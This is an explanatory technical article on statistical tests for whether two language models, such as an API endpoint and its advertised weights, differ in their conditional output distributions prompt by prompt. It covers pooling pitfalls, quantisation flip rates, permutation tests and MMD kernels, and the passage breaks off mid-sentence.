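# Comparing two language models prompt by prompt: conditional output differences and how to test for them

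## Language models as distributions over answers to a prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Most services pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt sent twice usually returns two different answers. If two models give different answers to a prompt, that is weak evidence that the models differ, since either one could have produced both answers. Comparing them is therefore a statistical problem, and the comparison has to cover the range of answers each model could give to the prompt and the probability of each answer.

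The question arises most often for people who use a model through an API, where a company runs the model on its own machines and returns the results. The company can save money by quietly serving a smaller model, or one that is quantised, meaning that its weights (the model's internal numbers) are stored in fewer bits (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*). Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had released.

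The same question arises when a model changes over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who fear that an update will break their applications, researchers who need to reproduce an experiment, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving it. A company that retrains its own model wants to know what else changed, and so does an outside auditor. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B (trained it a little further) on computer code, and their test could detect the change even on prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia paragraph.

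### What counts as part of the model

Write x for a prompt and y for an answer made of tokens z_1, z_2 and so on up to z_n. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, give the usual factorisation:

P(y|x) = P(z_1|x) × P(z_2|x, z_1) × … × P(z_n|x, z_1, …, z_{n−1})

If the first word of a model's answer to a prompt x is "Yes" with probability 0.6, and the model then stops with probability 0.5, the one-word answer "Yes" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities of each step in this way for every possible answer gives the conditional output distribution for x. Each prompt has its own distribution, and the spread within it is the within-prompt randomness.

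The weights alone do not fix these probabilities. For each candidate token i the model computes a score s_i, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, T:

P(i) = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

Take two tokens with scores 2 and 1. At temperature T = 1, the first has probability 0.73; at T = 0.5 it has 0.88, and at T = 2 only 0.62. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. This removes most of the randomness from a comparison between models, but Gao and colleagues object that it checks only the most probable token at each step. It cannot distinguish a model that says "seven" 60% of the time from one that says it 95% of the time. Some randomness also remains. Chauvin and colleagues observed that the scores themselves vary between identical requests, because other users' requests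 in the same batch affect the arithmetic and because successive requests run on different processors.

Other settings also affect the answers. Many services cut off improbable tokens before sampling, and many put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. Chauvin and colleagues recall three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. To a user, this is a change in the distribution of answers like any other. The comparison also depends on the maximum length of an answer. If the tester stops every answer after 50 tokens, the test cannot detect a difference that begins at the fifty-first.

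"Model A" is shorthand for weights together with settings, and someone has to decide which differences in settings should count. Zhu and colleagues hold the decoding settings equal on both sides. Chauvin and colleagues want to detect any systematic change, whatever its source, because any such change could spoil a replication. *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, instead treats 16 to 19 configurations of settings as legitimate, because honest providers choose temperatures, cutoffs, penalties on repeated words and default system prompts without documenting them. It then looks for answers that none of these configurations would explain. Both positions are defensible, but they define different null hypotheses, so an endpoint can fail one test and pass the other.

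Testers have also lost some control over the settings. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning, and they cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets a non-default temperature. Testers can therefore compare these models only at their providers' default temperatures.

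### Three kinds of equality

Let X be the prompt, Y the output and M the model identity, a label that is either A or B. Let π_A(x) and π_B(x) be the two prompt distributions, that is, how often prompt x occurs in the data collected from each model. The hypothesis that the models do not differ, prompt by prompt, is

P_A(y|x) = P_B(y|x) for every output y and almost every prompt x.

"Almost every" means that the prompts where exceptions occur have a total probability of zero. For a finite list of prompts, it means every prompt with nonzero probability. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) states the hypothesis in this form. Zhu and colleagues state theirs for all possible prompts, which is a stronger claim, and a tester can gather evidence for it only on the prompts actually sent.

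We can also state the same hypothesis as Y being independent of M given X. The left side of the equation above is the probability of output y given prompt x and M = A, and the right side is the same probability with M = B. If the two sides are equal, someone who knows the prompt can't predict the answer any better by also knowing the model, or guess the model any better by also seeing the answer.

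The second form is useful because statisticians have many tests of conditional independence, and Lee and colleagues show how to convert any of them into a test of two conditional distributions. Independence tests usually treat M as random, but a tester normally decides in advance how many answers to collect from each model. To correct for this, their procedure randomly draws the number of answers to use from each model and discards a few observations. They also require that both models could have received the same prompts. If only model A received questions about chemistry, the data cannot be used to compare the models on chemistry.

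Two other hypotheses look similar. One says that the pooled output distributions are equal:

Σ_x π_A(x) P_A(y|x) = Σ_x π_B(x) P_B(y|x) for every y.

One hypothesis is that the output Y is independent of the model M without conditioning on the prompt X. The other is that the joint distributions of prompt and output are equal, π_A(x) P_A(y|x) = π_B(x) P_B(y|x) for every prompt x and output y, so M is independent of the pair (X, Y).

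Joint equality is the strongest condition, since it implies both pooled equality and the absence of a conditional difference. It can fail even for two copies of one model, if one copy receives a larger share of programming questions than the other. When the prompt distributions are the same, π cancels from both sides and the joint hypothesis becomes the conditional one. Gao and colleagues rely on this when they write their null hypothesis with joint distributions but draw the prompts for both models from a single π.

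If two models have the same output distribution on every prompt, their pooled output distributions are also equal, provided both models receive prompts from the same distribution. However, equal pooled distributions do not imply equality on every prompt, because opposite differences on different prompts can cancel.

### Deciding from a sample

A tester never observes P_A and P_B directly, only answers drawn from them. Suppose a tester sends the prompt "Name a whole number from 1 to 10" six times to each model. Model A answers "seven" five times and model B once. The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that the models do not differ on this prompt. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two counts of "seven", which is 4 here.

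If the null hypothesis is true, the labels A and B have no connection with the answers, so any other way of assigning them would have been just as likely. There are 924 ways to give six of the twelve answers to A and the rest to B, and in 74 of them the counts differ by 4 or more. This procedure, called a permutation test, gives a p-value of 74/924, or 0.08. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed, not the probability that the models are the same.

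Before looking at the data, the tester fixes a level, commonly 0.05, and reports a difference only if the p-value is at or below it. The level caps the rate of false alarms. In this example the tester reports no difference, although five against one looks like a large gap.

Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference. Suppose model A answers "seven" with probability 5/6 and model B with probability 1/6. The test detects this difference in about 38% of repetitions with six answers from each model, and in about 91% with twelve. A negative result from a small sample is therefore poor evidence that two models are equal. Power also depends on the choice of statistic. If two models say "seven" equally often, a test that counts only "seven" cannot detect that one otherwise says "three" and the other "eight".

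With more data, there are too many relabellings to try them all, so testers draw a random selection. Chauvin and colleagues do this with a different statistic, built from average log-probabilities, but their p-value is still the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the observed one. Testers who can sample freely from one of the models can instead use Gao and colleagues' method. They draw both samples from that model, compute the statistic, and repeat this many times to see how large it gets when there is no difference.

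If A and B received different mixtures of prompts, shuffling the model labels across the whole data set tests whether the joint distributions of prompts and outputs are equal. This test can reject even when A and B are copies of the same model, because their prompts differ.

### What the tester can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and examine the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, and white-box access covers everything, including gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Zhu and colleagues use "black box" more broadly, applying it even to an API that returns log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens.

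According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have to rely on black-box interaction, while a company's internal teams may see everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers still decide what third parties can access.

A tester who sees only text has to estimate each answer's probability from how often it occurs, and long answers almost never occur twice. Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more than 10^255 different 50-token answers. Counting identical answers, as in the example above, does not work at that length, so practical tests score how similar two answers are, often with a kernel.

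Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to candidate tokens, and they greatly reduce the number of answers a tester needs. A tester who counts answers needs roughly 1,500 from each model to distinguish a probability of 0.60 from one of 0.65 with 80% power at the 0.05 level. An API that returns log-probabilities gives both values almost immediately, apart from the fluctuations described above. Chauvin and colleagues requested a single output token for the prompt "x", and in their experiments on small open models this was enough to detect one step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities, with between 5 and 20 per token. The restriction that removes temperature from GPT-6 Astra also removes log-probabilities, so outside testers of that model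 have to use its text output.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the tester has the advertised model's weights and runs a trusted copy locally, but pays for each answer from the API. The copy can supply any number of reference answers and compute how probable each returned text would be if the advertised model had written it. *API-TAIL* also depends on a local copy, which is possible only when the developer has published the weights. This rules out most of the strongest commercial models. If the provider also shares the random seed used for sampling, generation becomes nearly deterministic, as *DiFR* (2025) notes, and a check can come close to matching answers token by token. Oyama and colleagues don't sample at all. They compute the log-probability that each of 552 models assigns to each response in a fixed set of prompts and responses, which requires that kind of access to every model in the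 comparison.

More queries may partly make up for less access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own analysis model, and measured how well simulated audits performed. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive when the task was to detect that a developer had swapped in the response to some other input. None of their tasks compares the output distributions of two language models, so it is still unclear how many extra queries it would take to replace log-probabilities in that comparison.

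## How pooled outputs can hide or create a difference

Suppose half of a tester's prompts are medical questions and half are legal questions, and the tester records only whether the model refuses. Model A refuses 90% of the medical prompts and 10% of the legal ones. Model B does the reverse. Each model's overall refusal rate is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The pooled output distributions are identical, yet the models' refusal rates differ by 80 percentage points on every prompt. A hospital that switched from A to B would see refusals of its medical questions fall from nine in ten to one in ten. A tester who ignores the prompts cannot detect this difference, however many answers they collect.

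Pooling can also make identical models look different. Let A and B now be two copies of one model, which refuses 90% of medical prompts and 10% of legal ones. A's log comes from a hospital and is 90% medical, while B's comes from a law firm and is 10% medical. The pooled refusal rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% for A and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% for B.

When two models' logs contain different mixes of topics, pooling can reverse the direction of a real difference, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose A refuses 95% of medical prompts and 15% of legal prompts, five percentage points more than B on each topic, but the law firm uses A and the hospital uses B. A's pooled refusal rate is then 23% and B's is 82%.

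### Limits on the error

Total variation (TV) measures the distance between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It runs from 0 to 1, and for a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal it is simply the gap between the two rates. Write δ(y|x) for P_A(y|x) − P_B(y|x), and suppose both models receive prompts from the same distribution π. Then

TV(pooled) = ½ Σ_y |Σ_x π(x) δ(y|x)| ≤ ½ Σ_y Σ_x π(x) |δ(y|x)| = Σ_x π(x) TV(x)

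where TV(x) is the total variation between the two conditional output distributions for prompt x. The middle step is Jensen's inequality: a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function, and the absolute value is convex. For the opposite models the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.8. The two sides are equal only if, for each output, the difference never changes sign from one prompt to another.

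The same argument works for other distances. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over data drawn from P. It is convex in the pair (P, Q), so the pooled KL is at most the average conditional KL.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two outputs and acts as an inner product of their features. Each distribution has an average feature vector μ, and the MMD is the distance between the two averages. With a shared prompt distribution,

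‖Σ_x π(x)(μ_A(x) − μ_B(x))‖² ≤ Σ_x π(x) ‖μ_A(x) − μ_B(x)‖²

The right side is the ECMMD, the squared MMD for each prompt averaged over prompts. The loss from pooling equals the variance, across prompts, of the vector μ_A(x) − μ_B(x). For example, a kernel can equal 1 when two answers are both refusals or both non-refusals, and 0 otherwise. The difference vector for the opposite models is then (0.8, −0.8) on medical prompts and (−0.8, 0.8) on legal prompts, so the ECMMD is 1.28 and the pooled squared MMD is 0.

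When both models receive prompts from the same distribution, pooling can only understate the average conditional difference. A true pooled difference therefore proves that a conditional difference exists. The average conditional difference can itself be small when a large change affects only rare prompts.

If the prompt distributions differ, the pooled difference splits into two parts:

Σ_x π_A(x) P_A(y|x) − Σ_x π_B(x) P_B(y|x) = Σ_x π_A(x) δ(y|x) + Σ_x (π_A(x) − π_B(x)) P_B(y|x)

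Taking absolute values and summing over outputs gives

TV(pooled) ≤ Σ_x π_A(x) TV(x) + TV(π_A, π_B)

Only the last term can make the pooled difference larger than the average conditional difference, so in the population, pooling can overstate the difference only when the two models' prompt distributions differ. If the models are identical, the false pooled difference is at most the total variation distance between their prompt distributions. In the hospital and law firm example, that limit is 0.8 and the pooled difference is 0.64. Reweighting one log to match the other's mixture of prompts can remove the last term.

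### Separating the prompts from the answers

The joint distribution of prompts and outputs keeps the pairing that pooling throws away. For a pair (x, y), the ratio of the joint probabilities under A and B is the ratio of the prompt probabilities times the ratio of the conditional output probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over A's data gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

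KL(joint) = KL(π_A ‖ π_B) + Σ_x π_A(x) KL(P_A(·|x) ‖ P_B(·|x))

For the opposite models, the prompt term is 0 and the conditional term is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or 2.54 bits. For the identical models with unequal logs, these two values are swapped. The joint divergence is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a change in the model from a change in its users. For this reason, Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, compare the conditional distributions directly instead of using a joint test.

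Mutual information allows a similar accounting. I(M;Y) is the number of bits that an output reveals, on average, about which model produced it, and I(M;Y|X) is the number it reveals to someone who already knows the prompt. The information that the prompt and output together carry about M does not depend on which of them one reads first, so

I(M;X) + I(M;Y|X) = I(M;Y) + I(M;X|Y)

When both models receive the same distribution of prompts, M is independent of X and the first term is zero. This leaves

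I(M;Y|X) = I(M;Y) + I(M;X|Y)

Pooling loses the last term. A refusal alone does not show which of the two opposite models produced it, but a refusal of a medical question came from A with probability 0.9. The table gives the values for both examples, assuming each model supplied half of the answers.

| | Opposite models, same prompts | Identical models, unequal logs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled refusal rates, A and B | 50% and 50% | 82% and 18% |
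| Gap on each prompt | 80 points | 0 points |
| I(M;Y), from the output alone | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |
| I(M;Y\|X), from the output once the prompt is known | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| I(M;X), from the prompt alone | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| I(M;X\|Y), from the prompt once the output is known | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Joint KL divergence | 2.54 bits | 2.54 bits |

### Joint distances for image generators

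Researchers who evaluate image generators met this problem before it became common with language models. Their usual score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), converts real and generated images into features with a neural network trained to recognise objects. It then compares the means μ_1 and μ_2 and the covariance matrices Σ_1 and Σ_2 of the two sets of features:

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + Tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^{1/2})

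Many generators take a label, a caption or a sketch as input, which corresponds to the prompt. FID does not use this input, and *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (2021) observes that most evaluations of such generators did not use it either.

In *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019) built a case in which only the pairing of pictures with conditions is wrong. They drew 10,000 pictures of simple textured shapes and used a copy of the set as the generator's output. In 30% of the copies, they swapped conditions between pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as horizontal position. The swaps left the set of pictures and the set of conditions unchanged, and FID stayed constant however large the mismatch became.

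Their alternative, the Fréchet Joint Distance (FJD), appends the condition's feature vector to the image's and applies the same formula to the combined vectors. A weight α sets how much the condition counts, and α = 0 gives FID again. In the refusal example, we can code medical prompts as +1 and legal prompts as −1, and refusals as +1 and answers as −1. The outputs alone have mean 0 and variance 1 for both models, so their distance is 0. The covariance between prompt and output is 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, so the joint formula with α = 1 gives a distance of 1.6.

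A joint distance depends on what information the condition's features contain. When DeVries and colleagues used only the shape's class as the condition, FJD also stayed constant, because the class contains no information about position. Similarly, a joint comparison of language models still pools prompts that have the same features.

The Fréchet formula can also miss differences between conditional distributions because it uses only means and covariances. Suppose the condition is a topic label, A's answers vary widely on medical prompts and little on legal ones, and B's do the reverse. If the average features for each topic are the same in both models, FJD can be zero even though the models differ on both topics. *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* instead averages a distance between the conditional distributions.

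FJD scores are also hard to compare across generators that take different kinds of condition, as *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) points out, because the score changes with the features and with α. In *PromptSplit*, Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026) apply a joint comparison to language models as well as image generators. They object that earlier methods for comparing generators by their samples mostly leave out the prompts. Their method compares joint distributions, so it needs matching prompt distributions to isolate conditional differences.

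### Equal accuracy, different answers

The best-documented cases of cancellation in language models come from compression. A developer who quantises a model usually checks that its accuracy on standard benchmarks has not changed. Accuracy is a pooled quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compares the two versions' answers question by question and counts "flips", questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

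If answers change from right to wrong on a share b of the questions and from wrong to right on a share c, accuracy changes by c − b and the flip rate is b + c. The size of the accuracy change therefore cannot exceed the flip rate. This is the total variation inequality again, for the case where each model always gives the same answer to a given question.

Dutta and colleagues applied six quantisation schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and ran them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually stayed within two percentage points of the original model's, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and incorrect. Only one scheme, which kept 8-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate values, changed almost no answers. In some cases, as many answers became correct as became incorrect. The 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had the same accuracy as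 the original, to two decimal places, on Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, but 5.84% of its answers flipped. An 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the same as the original, but 12.4% of its answers flipped.

Compression can correct about as many answers as it breaks. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and its second choice. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so a small disturbance changes them more often. On MMLU, a four-option exam, the 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model changed 5.0% of the answers that had been right and 13.2% of those that had been wrong. The original model scored 63%, so these changes make up 3.2% and 4.9% of all questions. About half of the changed wrong answers became correct, compared with the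 third expected from a random choice among the other three options, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

The flip count also involves some pooling. It sorts outputs into right and wrong before comparing them, so it excludes changes from one wrong option to another. Including those changes raises the figure for this 4-bit model on MMLU from 5.65% to 8.08%.

In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much two models with the same accuracy can differ in which questions they get right. If both models score α, the share of questions they both get right can range from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. At 60% accuracy, that range is 20% to 60%, so up to 80% of answers could flip between right and wrong. In their experiments, Vicuna-7B scored 0.52 on Winogrande both before and after 6-bit quantisation, but the two versions were both right on only 29.4% of questions,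 which implies that about 45% of the answers flipped.

That figure needs caution. Winogrande has two options per question, so a score of 0.52 is barely above guessing, and two models guessing independently at that accuracy would both be right on 27% of questions. The test set-up may also have changed along with the model, because Llama-3.2-3B's score on the ARC science questions dropped from 0.741 to 0.628 at 8 bits. No 8-bit scheme lowered the ARC scores of Dutta and colleagues' models by much more than two points. Rababah and colleagues also report a "decision flip rate" of 31.8% for Mistral-7B on ARC, but they calculate it by subtracting the share of questions that both versions got right from 100%, which also counts questions that both got wrong. They report accuracies of 0.808 and 0.710, with both versions right on 68.2% of questions, so the flip rate, the share that exactly one version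 got right, is 15.4%.

A flip shows a conditional difference only if the same model would have repeated its answer. Rababah and colleagues scored the options and took the most probable one, and repeated runs gave identical results. With sampled answers, two runs of a model that refuses 90% of medical prompts and 10% of legal ones differ on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of prompts. That model and its opposite, which refuses 10% of medical prompts and 90% of legal ones, differ on 82%. A tester who counts flips between sampled answers therefore needs the flip rate between two runs of one model as a baseline.

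In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) measured such a baseline for a small model that chooses among named options. Varying the batch size and input order changed none of its 2,294 decisions. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of decisions on questions that resembled the training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. The average conditional difference depends heavily on the choice of prompts, although this result comes from one 421-million-parameter model, largely synthetic data, and benchmark questions on which the model was close to guessing.

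Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of them. At each position in a text, the original and the copy received the same preceding words, and Felicio recorded a flip if their most probable next tokens differed. The share of positions with flips was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation between the two next-token distributions, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95% of the copies. The preceding words act as the prompt, so this average is the right-hand side of the total variation inequality. The near-equality is an empirical result, and Felicio did not test fine-tuned models.

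The size of a conditional difference does not determine the pooled one. Felicio compared two methods of pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, on Gemma-3-4B. At the same KL divergence and almost the same flip rate, one method lowered GSM8K accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Repeated answers to too few prompts

Pooling can produce a false positive even when the two models and their prompt distributions are identical. Suppose a tester draws 20 prompts for A and a separate 20 for B from the half-medical, half-legal distribution, collects 50 answers to each prompt, and compares the 1,000 answers from each model as if they were all independent. If A happens to get 12 medical prompts and B gets 8, the expected refusal rates are 58% and 42%. A standard test on 1,000 answers per model treats any gap above about 4.4 points as significant at the 0.05 level.

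The error comes from the variance. Let p be the refusal rate of a randomly drawn prompt, which is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and let m be the number of answers per prompt. The average of m answers to one prompt has variance

Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/m = 0.16 + 0.09/50 = 0.1618

If the 50 answers came from 50 separate prompts, the variance of their average would be 0.25/50 = 0.005. The ratio of the two is about 32. Survey statisticians call this ratio the design effect, and its general form is

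design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, here 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The 1,000 answers from each model contain as much information about its overall refusal rate as 31 independent answers would. A test that ignores this reports a difference between the two identical models in about 73% of repetitions, instead of 5%.

Sampling more answers per prompt does not help. With 500 answers per prompt, the tester has 10,000 answers from each model, but they are still equivalent to only about 31 independent answers. One answer to each of 1,000 different prompts would count as 1,000 independent answers. Greedy decoding makes the problem worse because it usually produces the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, so ρ is close to 1 and the design effect is close to m.

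A permutation test that shuffles the labels of individual answers makes the same mistake. The tester can avoid it by shuffling whole prompts, each with all its answers attached. Felicio applies the same principle to the compressed models. It counts the 54 combinations of model and text collection as the independent units, rather than the 802 copies, because copies of one model scored on one collection of texts share most of what determines their results. A tester who can choose the prompts can address the problem more directly by sending the same ones to both models, so that an unlucky draw of medical questions affects A and B equally.

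## Sending both models the same prompts and testing for a difference

A tester who chooses the prompts can send the same ones to both models, so that any test of joint equality becomes a test for a conditional difference. The tester can also repeat each prompt as often as the budget allows. Most prompts in a log of real conversations occur only once, and a tester can't tell from one answer how much a model's answers to that prompt vary. Ten answers from each model to the same prompt form a small two-sample problem with a standard solution, and an experiment with 25 prompts is 25 such problems.

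### Shuffling the labels within each prompt

Suppose the models do not differ on prompt x, and the tester has n_A answers from A and n_B from B. Every way of giving n_A of them the label A was then equally likely, as in the earlier example with the answer "seven", and this holds for each prompt separately, however different the prompts are. The tester computes a statistic T from all the data, reshuffles the labels among the answers to each prompt without ever moving a label to another prompt, and computes T again. After R reshuffles,

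p = (1 + number of reshuffles with T at least as large as observed) / (R + 1)

The added 1 counts the observed labelling as one of the possible labellings. With it, if the null hypothesis is true, the p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower, for any sample size and any statistic. T can be the accuracy of a classifier trained to guess the model from the prompt and the answer, as long as the tester retrains the classifier after every reshuffle.

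For example, a tester sends two models the same medical prompt and the same legal prompt, six times each. Model A refuses the medical prompt five times and the legal prompt once, and model B does the reverse, so the pooled count is 6 refusals out of 12 for both models. The test statistic is the absolute difference in refusals on each prompt, summed over the two prompts, which is 4 + 4 = 8. There are 924 × 924 = 853,776 ways to reassign the model labels within prompts, and 7,276 of them give 8 or more, so the p-value is 0.0085. Testing either prompt alone would give a p-value of 0.08.

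The guarantee requires the answers to be independent draws, but a service can violate this. When Gao and colleagues ran their audit, Fireworks AI disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a similar request arrives. If ten answers from A are copies of one stored answer, the test can reject the null hypothesis even if A and B have the same weights. The tester should also alternate between the models, because if all of A's answers come from Monday and all of B's from Tuesday, an overnight change in the service looks like a difference between the models.

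### Letting a coin choose the model

A related test works even when no prompt repeats. *Panning for Gold* (2016) proposed the conditional randomisation test, which checks whether one variable still matters to an outcome once many others are known, for example whether one gene affects a trait given all the other genes. The researcher must know the variable's distribution given the others. They draw new values of the variable from that distribution, leave everything else unchanged, and recompute the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic gets when the variable has no effect of its own.

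For two language models, the variable being tested is the model identity M, the other variable is the prompt, and the outcome is the answer. If the tester tosses a fair coin for each prompt and sends it to A on heads and to B on tails, the chance of label A given the prompt is 1/2. Repeatedly tossing all the coins again and recomputing the statistic gives its distribution under the null hypothesis. The coin can be biased, so a tester who can afford to send only 20% of prompts to an expensive model can do so, as long as the new tosses use the same 20% chance.

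*A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes the general approach as assuming as much as possible about the explanatory variables and as little as possible about how the outcome depends on them. In genetics, it is a strong assumption that the distribution of one gene given the rest is known, but a tester who assigns the models by coin toss knows the assignment probabilities exactly and doesn't need to assume anything about how language models behave.

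The within-prompt shuffle is the same test with the counts held fixed. If every answer to a prompt has the same chance of being labelled A, then given that n_A answers have that label, every way of choosing those n_A answers is equally likely. When each prompt goes to only one model, the shuffle has no labels to exchange, but the tester can still toss the coins again. This test is valid but has power only if the statistic compares answers to different prompts. In logs collected by somebody else, the chance of each label given the prompt is unknown, and an impossibility theorem limits what any test can achieve if prompts do not repeat.

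### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

Counting refusals reduces each answer to yes or no, while the MMD can compare whole texts. Its kernel k(y, y′) multiplies the features of two answers entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the features record whether an answer contains the words "sorry", "cannot" and "doctor", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The kernel then counts how many of these words appear in both answers.

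In this example, the average feature vector μ_A(x) holds the share of model A's answers to prompt x that contain each word. Expanding the squared distance between μ_A(x) and μ_B(x) gives

MMD²(x) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are two independent answers from A, b and b′ are two from B, and E means the average. The right side contains only similarities between answers, so the tester never has to write out the features, which some kernels have in enormous numbers. If the models do not differ on x, an answer from A is on average as similar to one from B as to another from A, and the expression is zero.

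The tester estimates it by averaging the kernel over the pairs in the sample, leaving out the pairing of an answer with itself. In the earlier example, model A answered "seven" five times out of six and model B once. Suppose all the other answers were "three" and the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Within each model 20 of the 30 ordered pairs match, and between the models 10 of 36 do, so the estimate is 0.67 + 0.67 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.78. The true value is 0.89 if the models' probabilities of saying "seven" are 5/6 and 1/6. The estimate can also be negative. If both models say "seven" three times out of six, it is −0.2.

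### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues built their test, Model Equality Testing, on this distance. They choose a distribution π over m prompts. For each of N observations from a model, they draw a prompt from π and sample one answer, which gives a pair z = (x, y). Their kernel for two such pairs is

k(z, z′) = 1{x = x′} · k̃(y, y′)

The factor 1{x = x′} is 1 if the two prompts are identical and 0 otherwise, and k̃ is a kernel for the answers. Answers to different prompts therefore have similarity zero, even if they are word for word the same. Writing a_i and b_j for the pairs collected from A and B, the test statistic is

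T = [Σ_{i≠j} k(a_i, a_j) + Σ_{i≠j} k(b_i, b_j)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(a_i, b_j) / N²

To find what T estimates, give the feature list of a pair one block for each prompt. The pair (x, y) has the features of y in block x and zeros everywhere else. Model A receives prompt x in a share π(x) of cases, so its average feature vector has π(x)μ_A(x) in block x. The blocks do not overlap, and the squared distance between the two averages is

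Σ_x ‖π(x)μ_A(x) − π(x)μ_B(x)‖² = Σ_x π(x)² MMD²(x)

Every term is zero or positive, so opposite differences on different prompts cannot cancel as they do in pooled outputs.

Gao and colleagues, who use "MMD" for the squared distance, state that their kernel gives the average over prompts, Σ_x π(x) MMD²(x), which is the ECMMD. Their kernel actually weights each prompt by π(x)² instead of π(x). When all m prompts are equally likely, the resulting sum is 1/m of the average, or one twenty-fifth with their 25 prompts. This constant multiplies the observed statistic and its simulated values alike, so the p-value stays the same. If some prompts are more frequent than others, the two formulas differ by more than a constant. For example, a prompt nine times as frequent as another gets 81 times the weight instead of nine times. Dividing the kernel by π(x) restores the average.

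Gao and colleagues base most of their p-values on 1,000 simulations with the reference model. Their permutation version needs no extra answers. It shuffles the model labels across the whole data set while keeping each answer with its prompt. It had similar power in a smaller set of simulations. This shuffle is valid because they draw a new prompt for every answer. If a tester sends every prompt ten times to each model, shuffling across prompts can leave one model with thirteen answers to a prompt and the other with seven. T is then higher on average in the shuffled data than in real data from models that don't differ, so the test loses power. Shuffling the labels separately within each prompt avoids this.

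The kernel also requires repeated prompts. If each prompt goes once to A and once to B, no two answers from the same model share a prompt, so the first two sums in T are zero. Swapping the two labels on a prompt does not change the last sum, so T has the same value under every within-prompt relabelling and the test has no power.

### Three kernels for text

The choice of k̃ decides which differences between answers count. The one-hot kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, as in the "seven" example. For a single prompt it gives

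MMD²(x) = Σ_y (P_A(y|x) − P_B(y|x))²

which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Kernels with this property are called universal. With long answers, though, the sample may contain no two identical texts, and T is then zero under every labelling.

The all-substrings kernel takes partial matches into account. For every sequence of tokens, it multiplies the number of occurrences in one answer by the number in the other, then adds up the products. It is also universal, but so slow to compute that Gao and colleagues ran 20 simulations per setting with it instead of 100.

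The kernel they recommend is related to the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

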